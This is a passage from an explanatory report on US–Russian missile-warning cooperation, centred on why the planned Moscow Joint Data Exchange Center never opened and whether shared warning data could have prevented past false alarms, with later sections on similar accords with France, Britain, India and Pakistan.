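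Space Command's release of 4 January does not mention the joint center, and neither the Americans nor the Russian officers seem to have published a detailed report on its work. Claims that the center improved relations between the two militaries come mainly from American officials, who were proud of it and wanted to continue the cooperation. Captain Michael Luginbuhl of Space Command expected its procedures and lessons to help the two sides "move right into the permanent center". The two countries signed the agreement for that center on 4 June 2000 and intended to have it working in Moscow within a year, according to the White House.

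## Why did the permanent center in Moscow never open?

Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed the agreement for the permanent center in Moscow, the Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC), on 4 June 2000, less than five months after the temporary center in Colorado closed. It was the two countries' first agreement to run a permanent joint operation involving their armed forces, according to the White House's *U.S.-Russian Joint Warning Center on Missile Launches* (2000). Eight years later, their lawyers were still discussing who would pay if a drunken visitor wrecked the center's computers, and the center never opened.

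### Two heads and two displays

The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) gave the center an American and a Russian head with equal rights. Six crews, each with two American and two Russian officers, would work in shifts to keep watch around the clock. In all, the United States would send 16 people and Russia 81, including 50 guards and supervisors and six kitchen staff. The site was on Tayninskaya Street in Moscow, in a building that some accounts call a schoolhouse and others a kindergarten.

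The two heads would answer to a Joint Commission, normally led by more senior officers from the two defense ministries. The commission would meet at least twice a year and could decide only by agreement, so either side could block any decision. If it failed to agree within 30 days, the question would go to the two governments. The memorandum left the commission a lot to settle, including the center's working procedures, the size of the Russian support staff and the move from one phase of the exchange to the next.

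The two countries would split the costs equally. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* put the price at $7 million. In a separate statement, the two sides made all spending depend on available funds and, where their laws required it, on approval by Congress or the Russian government.

Each side would supply processed reports of what its satellites and radars had detected, in "near real time, if possible". The reports would not reveal which sensor had made the detection. This protected secrets about how well each system worked, but an officer in Moscow reading the other side's report would not have known whether one sensor had detected the missile or several. Comparing satellite data with radar data had helped American officers dismiss the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

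A Pentagon official told Nextgov that Russian data would appear on a Russian display and American data on an American one, and that officers from both countries would compare the two by eye. Video links would later carry the displays to the national warning centers. The plan went well beyond the arrangement in Colorado, where Russia had supplied no electronic data.

### Which launches would the center report?

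The exchange would grow in three phases, after a test period of up to 100 days.

| Phase | American and Russian launches | Other countries' launches |
|---|---|---|
| I | All detected ICBMs and SLBMs; space launch vehicles, with rare exceptions | ICBMs, SLBMs and space launch vehicles, if launched from American or Russian territory |
| II | Adds other ballistic missiles with a range above 1,500 km or a peak altitude above 500 km | As in Phase I |
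| III | As in Phase II | Adds ballistic missiles with a range or peak altitude above 500 km, if they would fly over or land in the United States or Russia; space launch vehicles whose initial course would cross either country within half an orbit; and launches that the sender thinks the other side's system could misread |

Phase I also covered American and Russian launches from other countries, such as Russian space launches from Baikonur in Kazakhstan. The memorandum defined a ballistic missile by its flight path, whether or not it carried a weapon, so a large research rocket counted as one.

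Neither side would probably have been required to report a launch like the Norwegian one of 1995 until the center reached Phase III. Even then, because that rocket was heading away from Russia, the duty to report it would have come from the clause on launches that the other side could misread. That clause relied on the sender's judgment, much as the 1971 agreement did. The Pentagon official expected to reach Phase III within a few months of completing Phase I, but only the Joint Commission could order the move to that phase.

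During Phase II the commission was also to consider reporting missiles that intercept objects above the Earth's surface. These would include missile defense interceptors, which later became the main subject of dispute between the two governments.

### A sample report

Appendix 3 lists the fields of a launch report. If the Minuteman III from the earlier example lifted off from Vandenberg at 09:00 GMT on 11 March 2027 and flew toward Kwajalein Atoll, a report at the Moscow center would look like this, with approximate figures:

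| Field | Entry | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Launch time | 09:00 | Hours and minutes in Coordinated Universal Time |
| Launch location | 34:45, 239:25 | 34°45′ north and 120°35′ west, with longitude counted eastward from 0 to 359 degrees |
| Generic missile type | ICBM | One of six classes, or "other missiles" |
| Launch azimuth | 267 | Degrees clockwise from north, so almost due west |
| Impact area | Near Kwajalein Atoll | The Joint Commission still had to agree on the format |
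| Estimated time of payload impact | 09:30 | Given only if known |
| Single or multiple launch | Single | |

A Russian officer could compare this with the notice the United States had sent under the 1988 agreement. The launch site, course and impact area would match the announced test.

The format would be less helpful in a case like the Soviet alarm of 1983, when the number of missiles was an important clue. It distinguishes only between single and multiple launches, so five missiles and 500 would produce the same entry unless the sender filed a separate report on each missile. The format also has no field for the sender's confidence, so a brief flicker on one satellite would look the same as a track confirmed by three radars.

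### What if the two displays disagreed?

The center's other main task under Article 2 was the "efficient resolution of possible ambiguous situations" in the warning data. For example, the Russian display might show missiles rising from Montana while the American display stayed blank. The standard reports would not have resolved this, because they described only launches that a system had detected. The American officers would have had nothing to report, so someone would have had to ask them what their system showed.

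The memorandum does not explain how the officers should do this. It sets no deadline for an answer and does not say whether the crew could call the national warning centers directly, or whether the American head could speak for the American government. It leaves the procedure for the Joint Commission to agree, and no agreed version is publicly known. Experienced officers were perhaps better placed than diplomats to write it, but the governments signed the memorandum without deciding what the crews would do in a false alarm, even though the center was meant largely to deal with false alarms.

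Article 3 also let either side voluntarily report falling spacecraft, other objects, and experiments in space that might disrupt warning systems. It mentioned the rarely used duty in the 1971 agreement to report unidentified objects, so the center could have become the regular place to make those reports.

### Notices before and after a launch

On 16 December 2000, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov signed a companion memorandum in Brussels that set out what a country had to announce about its own launches. The June memorandum had covered what each side's sensors detected.

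In *U.S., Russia Sign Missile- and Space-Launch Notification Deal*, Bleek (2001) cites a US official who had worked on the negotiations. The official said the deal required each side to announce ballistic missile launches with a range or peak altitude above 500 kilometers, though it could exempt launches in combat. Each side would normally announce space launches too, but could make exceptions, for example for national security. Alberque and colleagues say the deal covered a missile only if it exceeded both limits. The official's version seems more likely, since the June memorandum also treats range and altitude as alternatives.

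According to Alberque and colleagues, the notice had to arrive between 24 hours and 30 days before the launch window opened, and the window could last four days. The launching country could extend the window with one hour's notice, and it had to confirm the launch within 48 hours afterward. One notice could cover several missiles, as long as the confirmation matched it.

Under these rules, the Air Force could have announced the March test in February. If the countdown kept failing, it could have extended the window rather than issue a new notice a day ahead. Moscow would also have received a message confirming that the missile had been launched, which the 1988 agreement does not require. But Russia could still have fired the Oreshnik at Dnipro in 2024 without notice, because the rules exempt combat launches.

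Both governments wanted other countries to join. A Russian Foreign Ministry factsheet in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-Russia MOU on Missile Launches* (2000) described a computer system for 200 users that the two sides would base on the Moscow center. They had a year to put the memorandum into practice, a deadline that Bleek linked to the center's expected opening.

### Taxes and liability

Article 9 of the June memorandum had postponed the question of taxes and customs duties until the two sides had worked out the center's design. Article 15 left the Joint Commission to negotiate agreements on who would be liable for damage, and it prohibited construction until they were in force. A dispute over liability could therefore prevent construction from starting.

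Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, told a seminar in Washington in 2001 that Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on the equipment it brought in for the center and to accept liability for the construction, Fox News reported. He said the center might be ready for testing at the end of 2002 if the two governments settled these points within two months.

The project had also lost momentum when Clinton left office and President George W. Bush's administration reviewed its policy toward Moscow. The administration wanted missile defenses that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited, and it withdrew from the treaty in 2002. Hank Cooper, of the pro-missile defense group High Frontier, suggested at the same seminar that Washington should help Russia with its warning system only as part of a deal on missile defense.

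US officials feared that conceding on taxes or liability would set a precedent. They had some reason to, because the United States was also paying to secure and dismantle old weapons in Russia, and similar concessions on that work could have cost far more than the center.

The dispute lasted for years. In Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold*, Admiral James Ellis, who led US Strategic Command in the early 2000s, listed cost-sharing and liability among the unresolved issues. In 2005 the two governments reached an understanding that American officials thought could end the dispute, but the governments still had to work out the legal details.

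In 2006 the United States and Russia settled the same questions for a joint program to dispose of plutonium from nuclear weapons. If they could agree on liability for handling plutonium, they could presumably agree on it for an office. American officials hoped to use the plutonium settlement as a model for the center.

### Interceptors in Poland

In April 2007 two unnamed Russian officials described a different obstacle, the Bush administration's plan to put ten missile interceptors in Poland, in interviews for Arms Control Today's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*. They said Russia was still interested in the center but would lose interest if the interceptors arrived, because it did not want to reveal sensitive information about its warning system to a country deploying them.

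American officials seemed surprised. One told the magazine that Washington knew only of "relatively minor" and "resolvable" problems. Arms Control Today's *Russia Halts Missile Launch Notices* reports that in early 2008 US officials still said Russia had not told them it linked the center to the interceptors. By then the Russian government had released the Moscow site for another use, though it offered two alternatives.

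By holding up the Moscow center, the dispute over taxes and liability also helped to weaken the Hague Code of Conduct, a scheme with 128 member countries. When the United States joined the code in 2002, it said it would begin announcing its launches to the other members once the center's notification system was working. The system never started, so the United States sent no notices under the code. That was one of Russia's complaints when it suspended its own notices on 1 January 2008.

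At a meeting in April 2008, Bush told Putin he was worried that a misunderstood missile test could lead to nuclear war, according to a record of the conversation that Alberque and colleagues cite. They hoped to reach an understanding on the subject, but there is no evidence that Bush and Putin did. Their governments had already signed two agreements on it in 2000.

### The drunken visitor

U.S. and Russian lawyers and officials met at the Russian Foreign Ministry on 25 June 2008. A leaked cable, the U.S. State Department's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), describes the meeting in detail.

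The American delegation had based its proposal on the plutonium settlement. Alexander Bavykin, the head of the Russian delegation, replied that the center would contain no nuclear material, so it did not need rules written for a nuclear program. He asked what damage the Americans expected. John Arbogast, who led the American side, suggested a drunken visitor destroying computer equipment, an accident in the parking lot, or a design fault that made a terrorist attack on the center more harmful to its neighbors.

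By the afternoon, the two sides had agreed on most of the liability question. Neither government would sue the other, American government staff would have some protection from claims, and Russian subcontractors would be subject to Russian law. The two sides disagreed about American contractors. Bavykin wanted these companies to buy insurance and be subject to Russian law, because his ministry could not defend immunity for private firms before the Russian parliament. The Pentagon's lawyers agreed to study the point.

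The tax question seemed easier to settle, but nobody present had the authority to settle it. Colonel Yevgeny Il'in of the Russian Defense Ministry said it was a matter for the Finance Ministry. He suggested exempting "necessary" equipment from taxes instead of "any" equipment, and removing the mention of contractors. An American lawyer objected that the United States might then pay more than its half of the costs.

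The delegations discussed meeting again in early August, but it is unclear whether they did. Russia and Georgia went to war that month, and relations between Washington and Moscow became much worse. Jamison, who had said in 2001 that the dispute might take two months to resolve, probably attended the June talks, since the cable lists a Phil Jamison from the Pentagon's missile defense policy office.

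### From 2009 to the end

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev took up the project again at their Moscow summit in July 2009. According to *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification* (Collina, 2010), they announced that experts were stepping up their discussions on the center. In a statement on 24 June 2010, they promised further work on exchanging warning data. A working group under Ellen Tauscher of the State Department and Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov handled the talks.

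By then the purpose of the exchange had changed. Clinton's officials had wanted to make up for gaps in Russia's warning system, while Obama's saw shared data as a step toward cooperating with Russia on missile defense. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation described a later proposal for a "Joint Data Fusion Center" that would give NATO officers data from Russian radars on launches by countries such as Iran. The Bush administration had already linked shared warning data to missile defense. A National Academies Press list of American offers includes warning data centers in Moscow or near Brussels among measures to reassure Russia about missile defenses.

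This made the exchange more useful to Washington but also more controversial there. In June 2010 Senator Susan Collins spoke of concerns that the administration was secretly negotiating limits on American missile defenses. Defense Secretary Robert Gates denied that anything in the talks would impose such limits.

In May 2010 the United States decided to start announcing launches under the Hague Code without waiting for the center. According to The Moscow Times, it told the other members that it would announce most of its ICBM and SLBM launches, as well as commercial and NASA space launches. This removed one practical reason for opening the center.

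The talks about the center itself made little progress. Alberque and colleagues write that the two sides abandoned the effort after Russia violated the INF Treaty. The United States first publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014.

The June 2000 memorandum had probably expired by then. It was valid until June 2010, and the two governments could extend it only by agreement, for five years at a time. No extension is publicly known. Collina, writing a few weeks after the expiry date, calls the center "unrealized" and mentions no extension, and Alberque and colleagues mention only that the memorandum allowed for one. The governments could have extended it quietly, but the passage Collina quotes from their June 2010 statement refers to establishing "a mechanism", as if they were starting again.

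It is also unclear whether anyone in office proposed reviving the center in 2025 or 2026. The August 2026 appeal for wider launch notices, which the United States backed, resembles the December memorandum more than the June one and does not require a joint center.

### Law, missile defense or indifference?

The legal dispute over taxes and liability is the best-documented explanation. It was holding up the center by 2001 and was still unresolved in 2008, and under Article 15 it could stop construction. But even a 20 percent tax on the whole $7 million would have come to only $1.4 million. The two governments had settled liability for the plutonium program in 2006, and in 2008 their lawyers nearly settled it for the center in a single day. The dispute therefore explains the first few years of delay much better than it explains why the center never opened.

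Missile defense is a stronger explanation for the later years. According to Alberque and colleagues, Russia refused to carry out the December memorandum while the United States was advancing missile defense with NATO in Europe. This would also explain why Moscow stayed open to the center in principle but was slow to settle the details. However, in June 2008, over a year after the two anonymous officials made their threat, Bavykin told the Americans that it was important to have the center working soon. He may not have known about the threat, or the Russian government may not have made up its mind.

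In September 2009, Obama cancelled the plan for ten interceptors in Poland, which the officials had objected to, but the center still didn't open. This only partly tests whether the dispute over missile defense kept it from opening, because he replaced the plan with another missile defense system in Europe, which Russia also came to oppose.

Lack of interest on both sides was probably the main reason, because it explains why neither government removed the other obstacles. The Americans had hurried to finish the temporary center, although that project did not involve a dispute over Russian taxes. The permanent center got much less attention. Russia gave away its site, and the United States held up a $7 million building to avoid setting a precedent. In 2008 the leader of the Russian delegation could only promise to recommend the deal to his superiors, whereas a Russian president who badly wanted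 the center could have ordered the finance and defense ministries to settle it.

Neither government had a strong reason to hurry. Russia would have received better data than its own satellites could provide, but it would also have shown the Americans what its system missed. Geoffrey Forden, who co-wrote the 2000 study of false alarms, argued at the 2001 seminar that Russian officers would not rely on American data in a crisis anyway. The United States had good satellites and stood to gain mainly because a better-informed Russia would be less likely to make a mistake, a real benefit but one that is hard to see.

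It is difficult to prove that the governments were indifferent, however, and they kept returning to the project for about a decade. Most of the Clinton administration's records on the negotiations are still closed, according to the Clinton Library, so it is hard to tell why the administration signed the June memorandum before settling taxes and liability. A likely reason is that the two presidents wanted something to sign at their first summit.

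### How much more it asked than the 1988 agreement

The launch agreement of 1988 avoided nearly all of these problems because it asked so little of either side.

| | 1988 agreement | June 2000 memorandum | December 2000 memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Advance notice of one's own launches | Sensor reports on both sides' launches and some by other countries | Notice before and after one's own launches |
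| Launches covered | ICBMs and SLBMs | Ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles, in three phases | Most ballistic missiles above 500 km in range or altitude; space launch vehicles, with exceptions |
| Where it operates | Existing national centers | New joint center in Moscow | The same joint center |
| Foreign staff | None | 16 Americans in Moscow | Depended on the joint center |
| Left to negotiate | Nothing essential | Taxes, liability, impact area format, procedure for ambiguous situations | Depended on the joint center |
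| Result | Still in force | Never carried out | Never carried out |

The joint center planned in the June memorandum required a building in Moscow, construction contracts, customs forms and immunity for foreign staff. Some of this was unavoidable if officers from both countries were to work in the same room. But the two governments didn't need a shared room to exchange the notices described in the December memorandum. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers had been handling launch notices since 1988 and could probably have carried these as well, at least between Washington and Moscow. The governments tied the notices to the joint center instead, so the dispute over the building held up the notices too.

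## Would shared warning data have stopped a false alarm?

Neither joint center ever handled a false alarm, so the only evidence on whether sharing data would have helped comes from past cases and expert estimates. The strongest objection to sharing warning data is that the reassurance would come from the suspected attacker. Forden and colleagues doubted that Russian leaders would believe American data if they thought the United States might be launching a surprise attack.

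### What is a blank screen worth?

A hypothetical example shows how serious this objection is. Suppose that after an alarm, Russian officers think there is a 10 percent chance of an attack, and then look at a display of American warning data. If the United States has launched nothing, the display shows no launches 99 percent of the time. If the United States has attacked, 90 percent of the time it fakes the data so that the display still shows no launches.

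If 100 of 1,000 such alarms were real attacks, the officers would see a blank screen in 891 of the 900 false alarms and in 90 of the 100 attacks. So 90 of the 981 blank screens, or about 9 percent, would occur during an attack, and seeing one would barely lower the officers' initial estimate of 10 percent.

If the United States could fake the data in only 10 percent of attacks, 10 of the 901 blank screens would be fake, and the estimate would fall to about 1 percent. The value of the data therefore depends mainly on how hard they are to fake. A more reliable display would barely help, because the first estimate would still be about 9 percent even if the United States always sent a blank screen when it was not attacking.

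The officers' final estimate also depends on how likely they thought an attack was before they saw the shared data. In a severe crisis they might start at 50 percent, and then even the data that are hard to fake would lower it only to about 9 percent.

The planned Moscow center would have received reports only of launches that a system had detected, so an attacker could easily have hidden a launch by sending nothing. Years of accurate reports on test launches would have shown that the American system worked, but not that Washington would report honestly on the day of an attack. American officers at the center would have found it harder to deceive their Russian colleagues in person, at least if they knew the truth. But Washington could have kept it from them, and they would then have passed on false information without knowing it.

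Steinbruner (2001), in *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*, wrote that for an exchange to be trustworthy, both sides would have to share all their sensor data as it was produced and interpret it simultaneously with the same algorithms. They would also need to be sure that nobody could subvert the system or suddenly switch it off. An attacker would then have to fabricate a continuous stream of infrared readings, which would presumably have to match the clouds and sunlight visible to the other side's satellites. The two countries would have to reveal far more about their warning systems than either accepted in 2000.

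Forden thought the problem of belief was decisive, and in a later paper for the Cato Institute he called the Moscow center "inherently ineffective". However, *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021), a joint National Academy of Sciences study by American and Russian experts, argued that a second source is useful as a cross-check even if a government trusts its own source more. This is true, but how much the cross-check adds depends on how hard the data are to fake.

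### Three alarms replayed

The false alarms of 1979, 1983 and 1995 provide a rough test of each kind of measure. The table shows the time available and whether the measure could have helped the country that had the alarm.

| Measure | United States, 1979 (under 6 minutes) | Soviet Union, 1983 (about 15 minutes before radars could check) | Russia, 1995 (about 10 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | No, though it could have explained the takeoffs to Moscow | Probably too slow | Probably too slow |
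| Advance notice | No | No | Yes, if it had reached the radar crews |
| Data feed | Hardly | Possibly | Probably |
| Officers side by side | Hardly | Possibly | Probably |

American officers did not need Soviet data to recognize the false alarm of November 1979. Their own satellites and radars showed no missiles, and Soviet data that also showed none would have added only the suspected attacker's word. The Soviet government did lack information, and a prompt incident report could have explained to it why American aircraft had taken off.

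A data feed might have made that night worse. If it had come from the same NORAD computers as the false display, Soviet officers would have seen more than 200 Soviet missiles shown flying toward the United States. They would have known that the missiles did not exist, but also that American commanders might believe they did. A feed alone would therefore have given Moscow a reason to fear retaliation, whereas American and Soviet officers in the same room could have discussed the false display at once.

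In September 1983 there was more time. A satellite can detect a missile roughly a minute after launch, so Soviet officers had about a quarter of an hour before their radars could check the warning. A display of American warning data would have shown no launches during that time, and an American officer next to it could have answered questions within a minute or two. At the speeds the Pentagon estimated in 1977, sending and translating a written question and its answer could have taken most of a missile's half-hour flight.

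Moscow probably would not have believed the blank screen during one of the worst months of the Cold War. Soviet leaders also had a better test, since their own radars would have given them an answer they trusted if they were willing to wait. American data could have made a difference only if they were not willing to wait, and leaders in that much of a hurry would probably also have been the most suspicious.

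The Norwegian rocket of 1995 is the best case for sharing data. According to Forden and colleagues, the first three stages burned out below the Russian radars' horizon, so the radar crews did not see where the rocket had come from. Its fourth stage then looked like the second stage of a Trident missile. Russian satellites watching the American missile fields could show that no ICBMs had launched, but Russia could not rule out an attack by submarines. Officers reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes, almost to its highest point, before ending the alert.

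An American satellite report could have given the radar crews the launch location they lacked. American satellites reportedly detected all the Scuds that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War, so they would very probably have detected this much larger rocket. The report format later agreed for the Moscow center gave launch sites to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, or within about two kilometers. A report that precise would have placed the launch at a known research range on the Norwegian coast instead of in the sea.

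Russian officers would also have had more reason to believe this report than a blank screen, because it was specific enough to check against the radar track and confirm with a telephone call to Norway. Shared data are therefore more useful for explaining a real launch that someone has misread than for showing that there was no launch.

The Cato Institute paper supports a similar conclusion from past cases. It counts four false alarms in the previous 20 years, two American and two Russian. In three of them, leaders were reassured by their own country's reliable satellites. A new satellite system caused the fourth, in 1983.

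### Twenty to seventy percent better at what?

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, based his figure for the gain from combining the two countries' systems on research he oversaw with Russian scientists in the mid-1990s. He told The Christian Science Monitor that they simulated different countries firing missiles from the Middle East to Europe, at various targets and on various paths, and compared what the American system, the Russian system and the two together would detect.

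The gain came from combining American satellites with Russian radars, which stretched from the Baltic to Azerbaijan and could detect launches in the Middle East. Blair described the benefit as a better ability to detect attacks by third countries. He did not explain in the interview whether "better" meant detecting more missiles, detecting them earlier or tracking them more accurately.

We can also infer little about false alarms from his figure, because a gain in detection can come with more of them. Suppose that each system detects 90 percent of launches and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of nights, and that their errors are unrelated. If officers treat a report from either system as a warning, they detect 99 percent of launches but have false alarms on about 2 percent of nights. If they wait until both systems agree, false alarms fall to one night in 10,000, but they detect only 81 percent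 of launches. Preventing accidental war calls for the second rule, which requires each government to dismiss its own system's warning when the other side's system doesn't confirm it.

The 2021 joint study has a similar limit. Its Russian participants calculated that shared tracking data would let Russia stop five warheads with 12 interceptors instead of 22 to 24, at the same 95 percent chance of success. The American participants could not check the result because the Russian simulations were not public. The calculation also concerned defense against other countries' missiles. Like Blair's figure, it gives both governments a reason to share data about Iran, but it doesn't show that either would believe the other in a crisis between the two.

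### When the data conflict or stop

Steinbruner's essay is the most careful assessment of the Moscow center. It came out of a study group at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that included Blair, Forden, Podvig, Postol and a Pentagon official. The group discussed the agreement's terms but ran no trials, and Steinbruner alone took responsibility for the conclusions.

Steinbruner expected the center to be modestly helpful on ordinary days, when officers could easily confirm that no attack was under way. He worried about a military confrontation, even a mild one like the quarrel over Kosovo. Russia relied on retaliating quickly because its forces were vulnerable, so its officers would put far more weight on the American data just when they had most reason to distrust it. The reports would be filtered, perhaps delayed, and given without a margin of error. A Russian officer whose own readings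 differed could not tell whether the difference was a rounding error, a fault or a deception. Steinbruner wrote that nobody would license a nuclear reactor with such an obvious way to fail.

The earlier numbers can also show what happens if the feed stops. Suppose an attacker who cannot fake the data cuts the feed instead, and an innocent side's feed sometimes breaks down. The officers again start at 10 percent.

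| Attacker can fake the data | Innocent feed breaks down | Estimate if the screen is blank | Estimate if the feed stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 1% of the time | 9% | 53% |
| 10% of the time | 1% of the time | 1% | 91% |
| 10% of the time | 10% of the time | 1% | 50% |

The more reassuring the shared data are, the more alarming it is to lose them. If the feed broke down for an innocent reason during an alarm, the officers could conclude that an attack was almost certain, whereas without any feed they would have kept their estimate of the chance of an attack at 10 percent.

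A defender of data sharing could answer that a surprise attacker would want to keep the feed running, since cutting it would give the attack away. A dead feed would then suggest a technical fault. But this argument holds only if the attacker can fake the data, in which case a screen showing no launches would offer little reassurance.

A better reply is that feeds also stop for political reasons, and both sides know this. Russia walked out of the work on the Colorado center two days after NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, and nobody took this for the start of a nuclear attack. The last row of the table shows that if breakdowns are common, a dead feed is less alarming and a blank screen reassures almost as well. But the estimate in that row still jumps to 50 percent, so both sides would need another way to explain an outage quickly. Officers in a joint center could do that, provided their government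 had not just recalled them.

Steinbruner wanted to fix the problem by sharing more data. He called for precise reports on every launch, and for a trial in which the two countries would exchange everything they detected in one limited area. Some Russian experts wanted to begin with data on the missiles of a third country, such as Iran, because they thought Washington would be more open about those than about its own. But the Americans would have watched Iran with the same satellites, so sharing this data would still have revealed what those satellites could do.

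### Sensors that Russia could trust

Forden and colleagues preferred to help Russia detect missile launches itself. They worked from physics, satellite orbits and published information, so they could estimate what each system could detect but not how leaders would react. For costs, they drew on a Congressional Budget Office study of ways to improve Russia's access to warning data, which a congressional leader had requested.

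Sending Moscow a filtered feed of American warning data would have cost about $5 million over five years. Launching seven warning satellites that Russia had already built but left on the ground would have cost about $200 million. Three new geostationary satellites would have cost as much as $1.3 billion, though Russian experts thought they could build a new system for $675 million. Other proposals were to finish a radar in Belarus and build another to cover the approach from the Pacific. The more expensive options have an advantage over the feed because Russian officers would not have to wonder whether the United States was lying to them.

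The Russian American Observation Satellites program, or RAMOS, was partly aid and partly data sharing. Each country would have supplied one of two satellites that observed the same things from different angles. The United States cancelled the program in 1999, revived it, and cancelled it again in 2004, reportedly because the two governments could not agree on terms.

RAND, an American research institute, compared ten options in a 2003 report. Mosher and his co-authors first studied what could cause an accidental or unauthorized launch, then judged each option by the same criteria, with and without verification (Mosher 2004, *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*). The options included helping Russia with radars or satellites, keeping American missile submarines away from Russia, and making missiles slower to launch. None of the ten was a joint center for exchanging reports.

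Each country could put sensors around its own missile silos and have them send data directly to a monitoring center in the other country. Mosher found this option particularly compelling, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Beyond the Nuclear Shadow* (2003), a summary of a seminar on the report. Mosher's examples include heat, vibration and smoke sensors, video cameras, and switches on the silo doors. The signals would travel by several routes, so that one broken cable would not cut off data from a silo. Forden and colleagues had similarly suggested putting video cameras at missile fields.

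This scheme's data would be hard to fake because an attacker would have to deceive several kinds of sensor at hundreds of silos at once. If it had existed in 1983, a Soviet officer could have used it to see that the silo doors in Montana were shut.

In 1995 silo sensors would have helped much less, because the Russians feared a missile from a submarine. Forden and colleagues noted that cameras could not easily be adapted for submarines. The sensors would also have to be free of false alarms. Mosher thought it might take many years for the two countries to trust each other enough to allow access to their missile silos. Neither government is known to have installed such a system.

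### After Russia rebuilt its warning system

The American proposals of 1998 to 2003 were based on the premise that Russia's warning system had large gaps, which was true at the time. In 1995 Russia had nine satellites in elongated orbits that took turns watching the American missile fields. By 2000 most had failed or were drifting, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the system could work for no more than 17 hours a day. By the RAND seminar in 2003, Russia had one satellite for watching North America, and it could see the missile fields only a quarter of the time. According to the joint study of 2021, the satellite system stopped working in 2014.

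Russia then did much of what Forden had recommended, without American help. It spent heavily on new radars, and in December 2017 Defense Minister Sergei Shoigu claimed that they covered the country's whole border. Russia launched the first of its new Tundra warning satellites in November 2015 and the sixth in November 2022. It is not publicly clear how many still work. Ukrainian drones damaged the radar at Armavir in southern Russia in May 2024, so the radar network may also have had gaps since then.

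Postol still considers the system inadequate. Postol (2022) argued in *Route To Armageddon* that a nuclear explosion high above the Earth could hide an attack from a Russian radar for tens of minutes. In a statement published by the Institute for Public Accuracy, he said that Russia relies completely on ground radars for warning of a surprise attack. That seems too strong if even a few of the new satellites work. It would be closer to the truth for submarine attacks if the new satellites, like the older ones, watch the American missile fields but not the oceans.

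The rebuilding has weakened the original reason for sharing data, since Russia has less need of American satellites to fill gaps in its coverage. American data would now serve mainly as a check when Russian sensors disagree or only one can see the area. A later RAND study of how a series of faults could lead to war describes such a case. In its scenario, Russia has just lost a satellite, and the only other one in position detects flares near the American missile fields. Its operators can't tell whether they are seeing missiles, a fire at an oil or gas plant, or sunlight on high clouds.

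The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) observed that false alarms are more common early in a warning system's life, and the Soviet warning satellites in use in 1983 had been fully operational for only about a year.

Better sensors may also make leaders more willing to act on a warning. In 2004 Matthew Bunn of Harvard told The Christian Science Monitor that he could not imagine a Russian president launching missiles because of a blip on a screen, knowing how poor the warning system was. That distrust gave some protection against a false alarm, and the new radars and satellites have probably reduced it. Russian leaders should have fewer false alarms than in 2004, but they may find each one more convincing.

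Better sensors and shared data don't give leaders much more time. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* puts the time an American president would have to judge a warning at between zero and 20 minutes, and notes that sensors can't detect whether a missile's warheads are armed. In *Stabilizing Decisions* (2015), Vladimir Dvorkin, the former Russian general who saw no danger in the 1995 alarm, addressed the deadline itself by calling on the two presidents to give up launch on warning together and stop practicing it in exercises. Neither could be certain that the other had kept the promise, but a government that kept it could wait until the missiles on its screens were due to land, and would not have to decide whether to believe its rival's data.

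## Have the procedures spread to other rivals, cyber incidents and AI?

The Soviet Union first copied the 1971 agreement in accords with France in 1976 and Britain in 1977. India and Pakistan adapted the American and Soviet procedures in the 2000s. The United States and Russia extended their own procedures to cyberattacks in 2013, and the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. Nearly all the nuclear agreements based on the US–Soviet ones adopted either the duty to report an accident or the advance notice of a missile launch. No other pair of rivals is known to exchange warning data or to have planned a jointly staffed center.

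### France and Britain

On 16 July 1976 the French and Soviet foreign ministers exchanged letters on preventing the accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Britain signed a similar agreement in Moscow on 10 October 1977. Both follow the 1971 text closely. Each government promises to maintain its own safeguards, to immediately report any accident that could set off one of its nuclear weapons, and, after an unexplained incident, to avoid actions the other might misread. Urgent messages go over the hotlines that France and Britain set up with Moscow in the 1960s.

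The British and French agreements omit the American agreement's duties to report unidentified objects on warning systems and to announce launches toward the other side. Britain and France had little warning data of their own to report, because France had no missile-warning system at the time and Britain's main warning radar, at Fylingdales in Yorkshire, was part of the American network. But the Soviet Union had warning radars, and a false alarm showing a missile launched from the Atlantic could have looked British or French as easily as American. Only the British agreement might cover such an alarm, because it includes a general phrase about other unexplained incidents that create a risk of nuclear war.

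No accident notice under either agreement is publicly known. There may have been no accident serious enough to report, or the governments may have kept the notices secret, so the two agreements provide little evidence about whether the duty to report accidents works.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A missile can fly between them in minutes, which leaves even less time to check a warning than Washington and Moscow have. In a memorandum signed at Lahore in February 1999, the two governments promised to announce ballistic missile tests and report nuclear accidents. They fought a war in Kashmir a few months later and did not turn the promises into agreements until 2005 and 2007.

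The agreement of 3 October 2005 covers flight tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles launched from land or sea. A government must give at least three days' notice of a five-day launch window. It must also keep the launch site and the flight path at least 40 kilometers from the border and the impact area at least 75 kilometers from it. The US–Soviet agreement of 1988 had no such limits on where a country could test, but the United States and the Soviet Union were much farther apart.

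The notices have continued even when relations were very bad. In August 2019, India revoked the special status of its part of Kashmir, and Pakistan expelled the Indian ambassador. Pakistan still notified India before testing a short-range ballistic missile later that month. India's Foreign Ministry confirmed receiving the notice, which is good evidence because India had no wish to praise Pakistan.

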